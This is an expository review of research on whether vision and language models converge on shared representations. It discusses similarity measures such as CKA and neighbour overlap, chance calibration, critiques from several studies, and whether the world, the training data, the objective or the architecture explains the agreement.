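*Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, takes into account how similar every item is to every other, not just the nearest ones. For each model, researchers fill in a table with n rows and n columns, where the entry in row i and column j is the inner product of the vectors for items i and j. They then centre the table by subtracting the average of each row and then of each column, so that a general tendency for everything to look alike does not count as agreement. If K and L are the two centred tables,

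CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where each sum runs over all the entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 if the two sets of vectors have the same shape, apart from rotation and overall size.

CKA and neighbour overlap can give very different results. Suppose 500 animals and 500 vehicles form two distant clusters in both models, but each model arranges the members of each cluster at random. CKA is then close to 1, while the ten nearest neighbours overlap by only about 2%. CKA can also be low when the nearest neighbours match exactly. Suppose both models place 20 items on a line. In one model, the gaps between items grow very slightly along the line, and in the other, each item is ten times as far from the origin as the one before. Every item has the same nearest neighbour in both models, but CKA is only about 0.17.

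Huh and colleagues tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same modality. They preferred neighbour overlap because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. That is a fair reason, but their theory predicts that all the similarities match, and their evidence concerns only the closest items.

### Agreement by chance

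Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can score higher by chance, partly because their vectors have more dimensions. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so each item is similar to itself and to almost nothing else. Two tables of such similarities look alike even if the models have nothing in common. For n items represented by vectors of d independent random numbers, the chance value of CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, that is 0.5 for vectors of 1,024 numbers and 0.89 for vectors of 8,192. The chance value of neighbour overlap, when each item's k nearest neighbours are compared, is k/(n − 1), which doesn't depend on the number of dimensions.

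Searching for the best-matching pair of layers also inflates scores. Comparing each of one model's 24 layers with each of another's 40 gives 960 scores, and the highest of 960 chance scores is usually well above their average. Deeper models provide more pairs to compare and therefore more opportunities for a chance match.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by *null calibration*. They shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the pictures, and repeat the whole comparison, including the search over layers. After many shuffles, they find a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. They convert the real score s to

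max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ)).

A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20, and any score below the threshold becomes zero.

They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of models, each pairing one of 12 language models with one of 17 vision models, on the same 1,024 Wikipedia items. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that is sensitive only to short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the models seemed to agree on which items were neighbours but not on how far apart they were. Models of video and text showed the same overall contrast between CKA and neighbour overlap.

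Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They regard it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since models that matched completely would also share neighbours. Their evidence against global convergence is weaker than their evidence for shared neighbours, because a correlation of 0.45 is well above zero. They also acknowledge that there is no true scale of similarity to check a score against.

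### Larger collections

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested whether neighbour overlap persists when the search for neighbours of the 1,024 Wikipedia items covers much larger collections. They compared the vision model DINOv2 with OpenLLaMA, a language model with three billion parameters.

| Items to choose from | Overlap of ten nearest | Overlap of single nearest |
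|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

Even an overlap of 0.008 is about 12,000 times chance. But identical representations would agree in a collection of any size, and pairs of same-modality models kept overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. The overlap between vision and language stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues let the lists grow to 1% of the collection, about the same share as ten items out of 1,024. Koepke and colleagues conclude that what Gröger and colleagues call local agreement is really agreement about broad categories, as with the dogs in the example.

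They also checked whether similarity to vision models has kept rising as language models have improved. They examined 55 language models, including recent ones that beat the strongest model in the 2024 study on at least one benchmark. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the earlier trend predicted the newer models' similarity to vision models less accurately than their average did. On two measures closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued. All the vision models in this check were versions of DINOv2, so better vision models might still raise the similarity scores.

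Overlap also fell when each picture had several captions or each caption had several pictures. Koepke and colleagues attribute this to the way overlap is measured. If twelve pictures share one caption, a picture's nearest neighbours may be others from the same twelve, while the caption's nearest neighbours must be captions of other pictures.

They tested what vision and language models do share using photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 labelled classes, and captions of up to 500 words. For each model, they ranked all pairs of items by distance, then correlated the rankings between models. Agreement between vision and language models was 51–58% of the agreement among vision models. With CKA, which depends mainly on a few broad differences between items, it was 83–92%. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 100–250 words, so missing detail in the captions probably does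 not explain the whole gap.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share a coarse layout but organise the detail differently. But when they ranked distances only within single classes, the agreement between vision and language models was 77–85% of that between vision models, so the two kinds of model seem to share a good deal of fine structure too.

### Links and distances

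CKA and neighbour overlap differ in two ways at once. CKA covers the whole collection and depends on the size of the similarities, whereas neighbour overlap is local and depends only on which items are closest. You, Jang and colleagues tried to separate these differences in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026).

Another measure covers the whole collection without comparing distances. It uses each model's *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links that connects all the items with the least total length, like the shortest road network that joins every town. The score is the proportion of links that two models' trees share. After calibration, all 204 pairs of models scored above chance, and larger models generally scored higher. The measure ranked the pairs almost exactly as neighbour overlap did, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

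They then required the distances to match as well. After putting both models' distances on a common scale, they gave each shared link or neighbour the weight

exp(−|log(d_A / d_B)| / τ),

where d_A and d_B are its lengths in the two models and τ, unrelated to the calibration threshold, sets how strict the test is. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link keeps 91% of its weight at τ = 1 and 39% at τ = 0.1, but almost none at τ = 0.01.

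| τ | Share of neighbour overlap that remains | Share of tree overlap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The tendency for larger models to score higher also weakened as the test became stricter. You et al. conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on distances. Still, a remainder of 39% at τ = 0.1 is about what would result if the shared neighbours' distances all differed by 10%, so many of the distances may roughly agree across models. That agreement by itself would be weak evidence of convergence, because distances between points in high-dimensional spaces tend to be similar anyway.

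### Criteria of different strength

Shi, Han and colleagues argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) that these studies reach conflicting conclusions because their criteria differ in strength. Two models that agree on all distances also agree on the order of those distances, and models that agree on the order share every list of neighbours. Neither implication holds in reverse. The order of distances also determines the spanning tree, but sharing neighbour lists doesn't imply sharing a tree, or vice versa.

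Mathematicians call an ordering like this a lattice if any two criteria have a weakest criterion that implies both and a strongest criterion that both imply. Shi and colleagues' *Lattice Representation Hypothesis* holds that two models share the whole set of criteria they meet, and that training conditions determine which criteria separately trained models reliably meet. Huh and colleagues' theory predicts agreement on all distances, which is at the top of the lattice, but their main evidence is neighbour overlap, which is near the bottom.

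Shi and colleagues also traced part of the earlier negative results to how similarity was measured. In Gröger and colleagues' calibration, the layers with the most chance agreement tend to set the threshold, and these may not be the layers that match best. For example, a small model with a best score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.25 would have a calibrated score of 0.20. If a larger model had a best score of 0.45, but one very high-dimensional layer raised its threshold to 0.40, its calibrated score would be only 0.08, lower than the small model's despite the higher original score.

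Something like this happened in three of the four families of language models tested. The table gives the rank correlation between a model's size and its CKA with vision models.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues compared middle or final layers chosen in advance, the trend kept its direction after calibration in all four families. Calibrating the highest score over all layers may therefore have caused the loss of the trend.

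This reopens the question of global convergence but does not settle it. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. Calibrating each pair of layers before taking the highest score reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, a result Shi and colleagues had not predicted. The results also depend on how researchers prepare the vectors. Huh and colleagues cap extreme values before scaling each vector to the same length. Without the cap, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layers changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap, so even the neighbour-overlap trend, which had survived calibration, depends on the choice of method.

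The collapse in larger collections is partly an effect of scale. When Shi and colleagues increased a set of captioned photographs from 256 to 16,384, the overlap between vision and language models' lists of ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The overlap stayed nearly stable when the lists grew in proportion to the set. Koepke and colleagues had found the same stability, so the two groups disagree mostly about how to describe the results. Scale alone cannot explain why some pairs of models lose much more overlap than others. According to the fitted trends, vision and language models kept about 9% of their overlap over this range, pairs of vision models kept about 42%, and copies of one language model trained from different random seeds kept about 96%.

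Shi and colleagues' criticism of the spanning trees is more damaging. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. Tree overlap therefore mostly measures whether models agree on nearest neighbours. The remaining links matched more often than chance in at least 93% of model pairs, but it has not been established that they match more often in larger models.

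They also tested whether vision and language models differ only in how they stretch distances, like the two models that placed 20 items on a line. Stretching the distances while keeping their order explained only about 0.1% of the mismatch beyond what rescaling and shifting the distances explained. The models therefore differ in which items they place closer together, not just in how much closer.

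### Shared attributes

In May 2026, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, proposed an explanation of how models can share neighbours without sharing distances. It relies on the *linear representation hypothesis*, that a network's vector for an item is roughly a sum of directions, one for each of the item's attributes. The vector for a dog might be the sum of directions for "animal", "furry" and "four-legged". In their model, the vector for an item X is

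f(X) = A(Z ⊙ M) + η.

Z is a list of ones and zeros that records which attributes the item has. M lists the strength of each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The columns of A are the attributes' directions, and η is noise. Only Z is the same for every network. A dog and a wolf share many attributes, so their vectors are close in any network where the noise is small and the attributes' directions are nearly perpendicular. How close they are depends on the strengths, which can differ between networks.

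To test this, Bangachev and colleagues extracted features with sparse autoencoders. These features often agreed better between vision and language models than the original vectors did. This is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's finding that autoencoders with different seeds share few individual features, because comparing neighbours does not require features to match one by one. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) points out that methods that extract features this way already assume that only a few underlying variables are active in each observation. Their success is therefore not independent proof that the world consists of attributes.

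Two other results fit the model. Subtracting a network's average vector from all its vectors consistently raised agreement, which suggests that some differences are constant offsets. Language models and text-embedding models, which turn text into vectors for comparison, also agreed more about common words than about rare ones. The noise seemed to shrink with the square root of a word's frequency, just as the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples.

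Bangachev and colleagues also give another explanation for why wider networks agree more. With more dimensions, a network can keep the directions of its attributes closer to perpendicular, so the attributes interfere less with each other. They found this pattern across 30 models. If they are right, some of the rise in CKA with width reflects cleaner representations rather than just chance.

### What shared neighbours say about concepts

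It is well established that vision and language models agree far more than chance about which items belong together. If an item's neighbours are the nearest 1% of a collection, a vision model and a language model typically share one or two neighbours in ten, and they share far fewer in smaller neighbourhoods. Models of the same modality agree much more. It remains unclear whether models agree more on the whole layout as they improve. The studies are also not fully independent, because most of the comparisons reuse the same 1,024 Wikipedia items and many of the same older language models. None of these measurements explains why the models agree.

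Networks can also share neighbours without sharing concepts. A network that detects grass could list the same neighbours as one that detects cows if every cow in the collection stands on grass and no other animal does. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this kind of difficulty to the disjunction problem in the philosophy of mind. If part of an animal's brain becomes active both when it sees a horse and when it sees a cow on a dark night, correlation alone does not determine whether the activity represents horses or "horses or cows on dark nights". The paper argues that the measures behind the Platonic hypothesis cannot solve this problem, and suggests studying how networks use their representations in tasks.

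Models can also share a concept without sharing neighbours. The two models that arranged 1,100 dogs, one by pose and the other by breed, agreed that every one was a dog, but their lists of each dog's ten nearest neighbours barely overlapped. The word "dog" can therefore translate perfectly between two models that score low at a fine scale, and someone who wants to translate only that word doesn't need the models to agree about pose.

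High overlap is still useful evidence. If a label fits an item and most of its neighbours in one model, it will probably fit many of the item's neighbours in another model with similar neighbour lists. To test whether both models have the concept that the label names, researchers would need to separate things that usually occur together, for example by using photographs of cows on beaches and of fields without cows.

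## What explains convergence: the world, the data, the objective or the architecture

Vision and language models agree far more than expected by chance about which items belong together. Huh and colleagues think this is because both are approaching the same model of reality. They reason that separately trained learners would be unlikely to agree unless each was tracking the world, so each probably is.

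The measurements support the first premise, at least for nearest neighbours. Whether the second is true depends on what else could have made the learners agree. Two students who give the same answer to a hard problem are probably right if they worked separately, but their agreement means little if both copied from the same website.

The strength of the evidence is the ratio

P(agreement | the learners track the world) / P(agreement | they do not).

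Suppose learners that track the world agree on some test 90% of the time. If learners that don't track it agree only 1% of the time, then agreement raises the odds that the learners track the world by a factor of 90. But if shared training data would make learners agree 80% of the time even when they don't track the world, agreement raises those odds by a factor of only about 1.1.

### Perrin's atoms and the number of witnesses

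Jean Perrin's case for atoms shows how strong the inference can be. By 1913 he had collected about a dozen ways to calculate Avogadro's number, which is roughly the number of atoms in a gram of hydrogen. One method used the jiggling of tiny grains suspended in water. Others used the blue of the sky, the viscosity of gases or the helium that radium gives off. The results ranged from about 6 to 7.5 × 10²³, and the modern value is 6.02 × 10²³. A mistake about how air scatters light would not affect a measurement of helium, so if matter were not made of atoms, we would have no reason to expect these results to agree even roughly.

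Even these methods were not completely independent. Perrin's figures from suspended grains, about 6.5 to 6.9 × 10²³, were all too high. He used similar grains each time, so an error in measuring them could have raised several figures together. The agreement between the grain and helium figures is therefore better evidence than the agreement among the grain methods.

We can calculate how much shared errors matter. Suppose k witnesses estimate the same quantity, their errors are equally large, with variance σ², and the errors of any two witnesses have correlation r. The average of their estimates then has variance

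σ² × [1 + (k − 1)r] / k.

The average of m independent witnesses has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of witnesses,

m = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

| Witnesses | Correlation between errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.7 |

Ten models whose errors correlate at 0.8 provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent models, and training another 990 like them adds almost nothing. Two models whose errors correlate at 0.2 provide better evidence than all 1,000 of those models.

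Researchers can't estimate r from a similarity score such as CKA, because r measures whether the models make the same errors. Two very accurate models may have similar representations even if their few mistakes are unrelated. Researchers instead need to test the models on questions whose answers are already known from another source.

### Changing one thing at a time

To find out what caused an agreement, researchers have to change one possible cause and hold the others fixed. Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016) designed an early study this way, *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics*, to learn why a network that recognises objects had come to resemble the human brain. They isolated the effect of the architecture with an untrained copy of the network, and tested the effect of the task with a network trained to recognise scenes instead. They tested the training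 procedure itself by training networks on randomly assigned labels or on images of noise.

Many studies instead compare existing models, which usually differ in several ways at once. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* warns that training method and dataset size are strongly correlated across the models it tested. In its tests, transformers seemed to match human behaviour better than convolutional networks, but the difference vanished among recent designs. This was because many of the older convolutional networks were worse at learning from large datasets.

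### Shared training data

Models of matter provide good evidence about the effect of training data, because several architectures have been trained on the same datasets. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 models, most of them models of molecules, materials or proteins. On materials like those in the training data, models that shared a dataset had more similar representations than models that shared an architecture. For example, a model with the eSEN architecture trained on the OMat24 dataset was closer to a model with the EqV2 architecture trained on the same dataset than to another eSEN model trained on different data.

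The choice of images also affects how well vision models predict the activity of neurons in the visual cortex. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* twice compared networks trained on different datasets, using two architectures and four datasets in all. In both comparisons, the network trained on ImageNet's one million photographs made the best predictions. One of the other datasets had 3.5 billion images from Instagram, so the amount of data cannot explain the result. The training objective might, because one dataset pairs images with text, and models trained on such pairs usually have a different objective from models trained on ImageNet's labels.

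These results do not explain why shared data makes models agree. Two models might agree because they were trained on the same photographs, or because they would have learned the same patterns from any photographs of the same things. Training them on separate halves of one collection would rule out the first explanation, but it would not remove biases that affect the whole collection, because the same people and websites supplied both halves.

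### The training objective

In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2024) measured how similar the representations of 64 vision models were on each of 23 sets of test images. They checked whether the pairs of models that were most alike on one set were also most alike on another. The correlation between two sets averaged 0.756, so the pattern carried over fairly well.

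Ciernik and colleagues found that the similarity between models' representations carried over best from one dataset to another among *self-supervised* models, which learn from unlabelled images, for instance by matching two views of the same picture. It carried over worst between models trained on class labels and models trained to match images to text. Architecture and model size made less difference. These findings concern how consistent the similarity was across datasets, not how high it was. Similarity was highest among the models trained to match images to text.

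The objectives were also partly confounded with the data, as Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge. Only image-text models were trained on the largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k learned from labels.

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, controlled the comparison more closely by using nine networks with the same architecture but different tasks, such as naming objects, working out how far an image had been rotated and solving jigsaw puzzles. They split each network's activity into *dimensions*, independent directions along which it varies from image to image, and tested how well they could predict each dimension from the activity of each of the other networks. A dimension that they could predict well from most of the other networks has a universality score near 1.

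Most dimensions scored close to 0, but a small number scored very high. Chen and Bonner found the same pattern in 19 networks with different architectures trained on the same task, and in 20 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. So most of what a network represents is specific to that network, even when another network has the same architecture, task and data. The small shared part does not seem to depend much on the task. This is compatible with Ciernik and colleagues' result, because models can share a few dimensions while the objective affects how they differ in the rest.

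A training objective can sometimes have the same effect as an architecture. Some models of matter are designed so that when a molecule is rotated, the predicted forces always rotate with it. The Orb V3 models have no such guarantee, but some versions are trained with a penalty for breaking the rule. Edamadaka and colleagues found that these versions closely resembled the models with the guarantee, while versions without the penalty did not. The two kinds of Orb V3 also differ in how they calculate forces, so the penalty may not be the whole explanation.

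### Architecture and untrained networks

Edamadaka and colleagues also tested models of materials on large molecules unlike anything most of them had learned from. The similarities between models now followed their architecture rather than their training data. Almost all of the models performed poorly, but their representations contained nearly the same information and all left out features needed to describe the molecules. This agreement was a sign that the models were relying on what their designs had in common.

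If architecture can produce agreement without successful learning, untrained networks should agree too. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness, then repeated the comparison using copies of the models with random weights. The table gives their results and the scores expected by chance for unrelated random vectors of 4,096 numbers, a common size in such models.

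| Compared | CKA | Shared among five nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained models | 0.864 | 59.2% |
| Trained models | 0.612 | 43.5% |
| Unrelated random vectors | 0.84 | 0.6% |

The untrained models were more alike than the trained ones. The CKA score of 0.864 is weak evidence by itself, because it is barely above chance for vectors of 4,096 numbers. But both groups shared far more neighbours than expected by chance.

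Usama and Chang conclude that training makes initially similar models diverge, and that much of their remaining similarity comes from their shared architecture. They tested only transformers, so the study does not show what networks with very different designs would have in common before training. They also recorded activity only at the last piece of text in each problem. The score of 0.612 for trained models is hard to reconcile with scores between 0.83 and 0.90 for trained models elsewhere in the paper, and Usama and Chang do not explain the difference.

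The agreement among untrained networks may also come partly from the wording of the problems, not only from their architecture. An untrained transformer mixes random vectors for the pieces of text in a problem, so two problems with many words in common could end up close together in any such network. For images, Chen and Bonner found that untrained networks share some dimensions too, and they attribute these to regularities in the images that survive even random processing.

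The result shows that a high similarity score is not evidence of learning until someone has compared it with the score for untrained networks. A drop in similarity does not mean that training takes models further from reality, because models can become less alike as each becomes more accurate, just as ten good maps of a city are less alike than ten blank sheets of paper.

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence Between Brains and DINOv3*, found a different pattern when they measured how well seven vision models predicted human brain activity. The trained models had similar scores, while the untrained models' scores varied more widely. This does not contradict Usama and Chang, because two models can predict brain activity equally well without resembling each other. The vision models also had more varied architectures, including both transformers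 and convolutional networks, which probably made them less alike before training.

Comparing architectures cannot reveal a bias that they all share. *Representation Biases* reports that networks tend to represent some features, such as those that are simple to compute or common in the data, more strongly than others, even when all matter equally for the task. Transformers, convolutional networks and simpler designs all have such biases.

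Such a bias can make networks look more similar than they are. Suppose two networks each represent two unrelated features, an easily computed one that they share and a second that differs between them. If each feature accounts for half of the variation in each network's activity, CKA is 0.5. If the easy feature accounts for 90%, CKA is 0.99, although their other features are still completely different.

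### What people choose to record

People usually photograph things at eye level, put the subject near the middle and ignore blank walls. They caption what they have words for and label images with categories that interest them. Many comparisons of vision and language models use Wikipedia items, which involve even more selection because an editor chose each picture to illustrate an article and someone wrote a caption for it. Some of the agreement between the models could therefore come from people's habits.

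Raugel and colleagues trained three copies of one vision model from scratch, each on 10 million images of a different kind. The first learned from ordinary pictures such as web photographs and street views, the second from satellite images and the third from microscope images of cells. An earlier version of their paper, *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025), reports that all three became better at predicting human brain activity as they trained. The model trained on ordinary pictures ended up predicting activity best in both the first visual area of the cortex and a region of the prefrontal cortex.

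A network does not need everyday photographs to become somewhat more brain-like, but they help. It is less clear that they help because people chose what to photograph. The researchers recorded people's brains while they looked at everyday scenes and objects, so the satellite and cell models had to process pictures unlike those they had learned from. Everyday photographs also differ from the other images in viewpoint and scale, as well as in how the subject was chosen. A camera on a dog's collar that took a picture every minute would have a similar viewpoint without a person choosing the subject.

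Language could be another source of human influence, since some language models can predict activity in people's visual cortex. Some researchers have suggested that this is because language shapes human vision. *Monkey See, Model Knew* compared four people with six macaques that saw the same 1,000 captioned images. Language models predicted activity in the visual cortex in very similar ways in both species. Macaques have no language, so these predictions do not depend on the viewer having language. Human influence could still come from the pictures and captions, since people chose the pictures and wrote the captions.

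Human perception has less influence on data about molecules. Some of the models that Edamadaka and colleagues compared read a molecule as a string of letters and symbols showing which atoms are bonded. Others use the positions of its atoms in space. On small molecules, some string-based models agreed with position-based models more than any vision model had agreed with a language model on the same measure. These molecules were close to their most stable shapes, which their bonds largely determine, so the two descriptions contained much the same information.

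Models of materials also became more similar to the best model as their energy predictions improved. This is some of the better evidence that models can agree because they have learned about the same things. Even so, chemists chose which molecules and materials to include, and most of the energies came from density functional theory, an approximation to quantum mechanics, rather than from experiments. Nearly all the materials models relied on versions of the same approximation within that theory. If that approximation gives the wrong energy for some material, the models will tend to learn the same error. The models that read strings did not learn from these energies, so these shared errors cannot explain why they agreed with the others.

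### The choice of test items

The result can also depend on which inputs researchers show the models, even if the models stay the same. Huh and colleagues predict that models that perform well will have similar representations. Ciernik and colleagues found that this was true for some sets of images but not for others. On a set with a single subject, such as flowers, no two models that performed well had very different representations. On ImageNet, which covers many subjects, many pairs of models performed well but had very different representations.

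They suggest that only a few features distinguish one flower from another, so every successful model has to use them. A more varied collection of images offers more ways to succeed, since a model might recognise a boat by its shape or by the water around it. If this is right, a researcher can make convergence look stronger or weaker by choosing a narrower or broader set of test images.

The difficulty of the test can also affect agreement. Usama and Chang found that language models were more alike on problems most of them got wrong than on those most of them got right, with CKA scores of 0.897 and 0.830. Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. After seeing these results, they suggested that arithmetic can be done correctly in only a few ways, so models that succeed have to work similarly, whereas in other subjects models can reach the right answer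 in different ways. They say this explanation needs independent testing.

Agreement on familiar objects may also not extend to unfamiliar ones. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, compared 14 convolutional networks with human brain activity. The networks could fully match the early stages of visual processing for real-world objects, but not the later stages. For artificial objects, they did not fully match either set of stages.

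### Brains as witnesses

Comparing a neural network with a brain might seem a more independent test than comparing it with a second network, because brains are products of evolution and childhood rather than engineering. Chen and Bonner compared their networks with the brain activity of eight people who looked at 872 photographs. The dimensions that the networks shared were also the most similar to activity in the visual cortex. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain.

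Part of this result reflects how much each dimension varies, since dimensions with high variance are easier to find in any system. Among networks with different architectures, the rank correlation between universality and similarity to the brain was 0.65, and it fell to 0.40 when Chen and Bonner controlled for each dimension's rank by variance. The dimensions that untrained networks shared were much less brain-like than those that trained networks shared, so random processing of the same photographs cannot explain all of the match, and learning contributed to it.

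Most of these comparisons test whether a weighted sum of a network's activity can predict activity in the brain. For the largest model that Raugel and colleagues studied, the average correlation rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after. At the best-predicted location in the brain, the correlation was 0.45, which means the model predicted about 20% of the variation there. Noise in the recordings limits these correlations, so they probably understate the similarity, but the networks and the brain could still differ greatly.

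In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) evaluated more than 600 models trained under controlled conditions. Across architectures and training datasets, the models' behaviour kept becoming more like that of primates as the models grew, but their similarity to neural activity levelled off. If brains and models were converging on one representation of the world, we might expect both measures to keep rising.

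Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2021), in *What can 5.17 billion regression fits tell us about artificial models*, compared 72 vision models and also found that large differences in architecture had very little effect on how well models predicted brain activity, but that the training task had a clear effect. The task result seems to conflict with Chen and Bonner's conclusion that tasks play a minor role, but the two studies compared different sets of models and tasks. In both studies, the choice between a transformer and a convolutional network mattered little.

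The evidence on language is similarly mixed. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies of language models and brain activity and concluded that, on the whole, they support convergence. Several of the studies found that larger models predict brain activity better. However, one controlled for the longer vectors of larger models by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design, and the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. Another found that a model trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, predicted brain activity nearly as well as models trained on billions.

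Brains are therefore only partly independent of neural networks. They were not trained by the methods used for networks, but in most of these studies, people chose the photographs or wrote the text, and other people's brains responded to them. The macaques provide better evidence on this point, although they also saw photographs taken by people.

### Human selection is also part of the world

The world causes the data, so it can be misleading to ask whether models agree because of the world or because of their data. For example, a photograph of a dog depends on the dog, the light and the camera, and a model that learns from the photograph can learn about all three.

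Human selection is part of the world too. Photographers tend to put their subjects near the middle of the frame, and a model that learns this can use it to predict new photographs. By the tests of compression and prediction, it has found a real pattern. But the pattern is in what photographers do, so it isn't evidence about where dogs spend their time. The philosopher Ryan Nefdt has argued that languages are also real patterns. If he is right, two language models that both learn that English adjectives usually come before nouns have found a real pattern in English, but not in the things that English speakers describe.

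*The Concept of Representation in ML* distinguishes two readings of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. The stronger reading is that models are recovering the structure of reality itself, much as some philosophers think successful scientific theories gradually reveal it. The weaker reading is that different models converge on a statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations. The experiments fit the weaker reading fairly well, but that structure can include photographers, editors and chemists, since they all help generate the observations.

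A more useful question is which changes a pattern would survive. If models no longer converge on it when a different group of people takes the photographs, the pattern probably reflected the first group's habits. If models still converge on it when machines take pictures at random, and when other models learn from sound or radar, human selection becomes a much less plausible explanation. Perrin's case is similar, because experiments on grains in water and on helium from radium gave the same value for Avogadro's number.

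### Shared errors and unshared truths

Learners can agree and all be wrong. Almost everyone sees the moon as larger near the horizon than overhead, though its image on the retina is no larger there. In Usama and Chang's study, pairs of models had more similar representations on problems that both got wrong (0.959) than on problems that both got right (0.897). The models of materials also gave similar but poor descriptions of unfamiliar molecules. Networks may also share non-robust features that come partly from the cameras or the file format.

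Learners can also be right without agreeing. Edamadaka and colleagues found that one small-molecule model, MACE-OFF, predicted the energies of a standard set of molecules very well, but its representations differed from those of the other good models. They infer that MACE-OFF had learned something that works only for molecules of that kind, and note that one of the other models did much better on a more varied test. They may be right, but the evidence is the second test, not the lack of agreement. Without a test on new molecules, a model that was the first to find a useful regularity would look the same.

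The same caution applies to the many dimensions that Chen and Bonner found in only one network. Some may be left over from the random starting weights, while others could be real patterns that most networks miss. A low universality score does not distinguish between the two.

### An experiment to separate the causes

The experiments so far usually change the images, the objective or the architecture, but not the world the images show. Researchers could change all of these in a simulation, for example by building two worlds that contain the same coloured objects. In one, red objects sink in water and blue ones float, whatever their shape. In the other, round objects sink and square ones float, whatever their colour.

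They would record each world in two ways, giving four datasets. Some cameras would take pictures at random times and places. Others would follow rules that imitate a photographer, such as centring the largest object and skipping empty scenes. Training three architectures with three objectives on each dataset, with five random seeds, would take 180 networks. Each network should have its own sample of pictures, so that no two networks learn from the same image. At least one objective should involve predicting what happens next in a film, since a network that only has to name colours can do so without learning what sinks.

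The researchers would then test all the networks on the same pictures of single objects on a plain background, with no water. If the world explains the networks' agreement, networks from the same world should be more alike than networks from different worlds, even if their training pictures came from different kinds of camera. Networks from the first world should tend to group the objects by colour, and those from the second by shape. If selection explains the agreement, networks trained on pictures from the same kind of camera should be more alike, whichever world they came from. The researchers could measure the effects of objective and architecture in the same way, and compare every score with that of untrained networks.

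Because they would know which objects sink, they could also have every network predict this and measure how strongly the networks' errors correlate. They could then use the witness formula to calculate how many independent witnesses the 45 networks from each dataset are equivalent to.

A simulated world is much simpler than the real one, and its programmers would have decided which regularities it contains. The next step would therefore be to record real streets, forests and kitchens with cameras on timers, microphones and radar, and to ask people to take photographs in the same places. Researchers cannot change how things behave in a real forest, but they can check whether networks trained separately on each of these sources still represent the same things.
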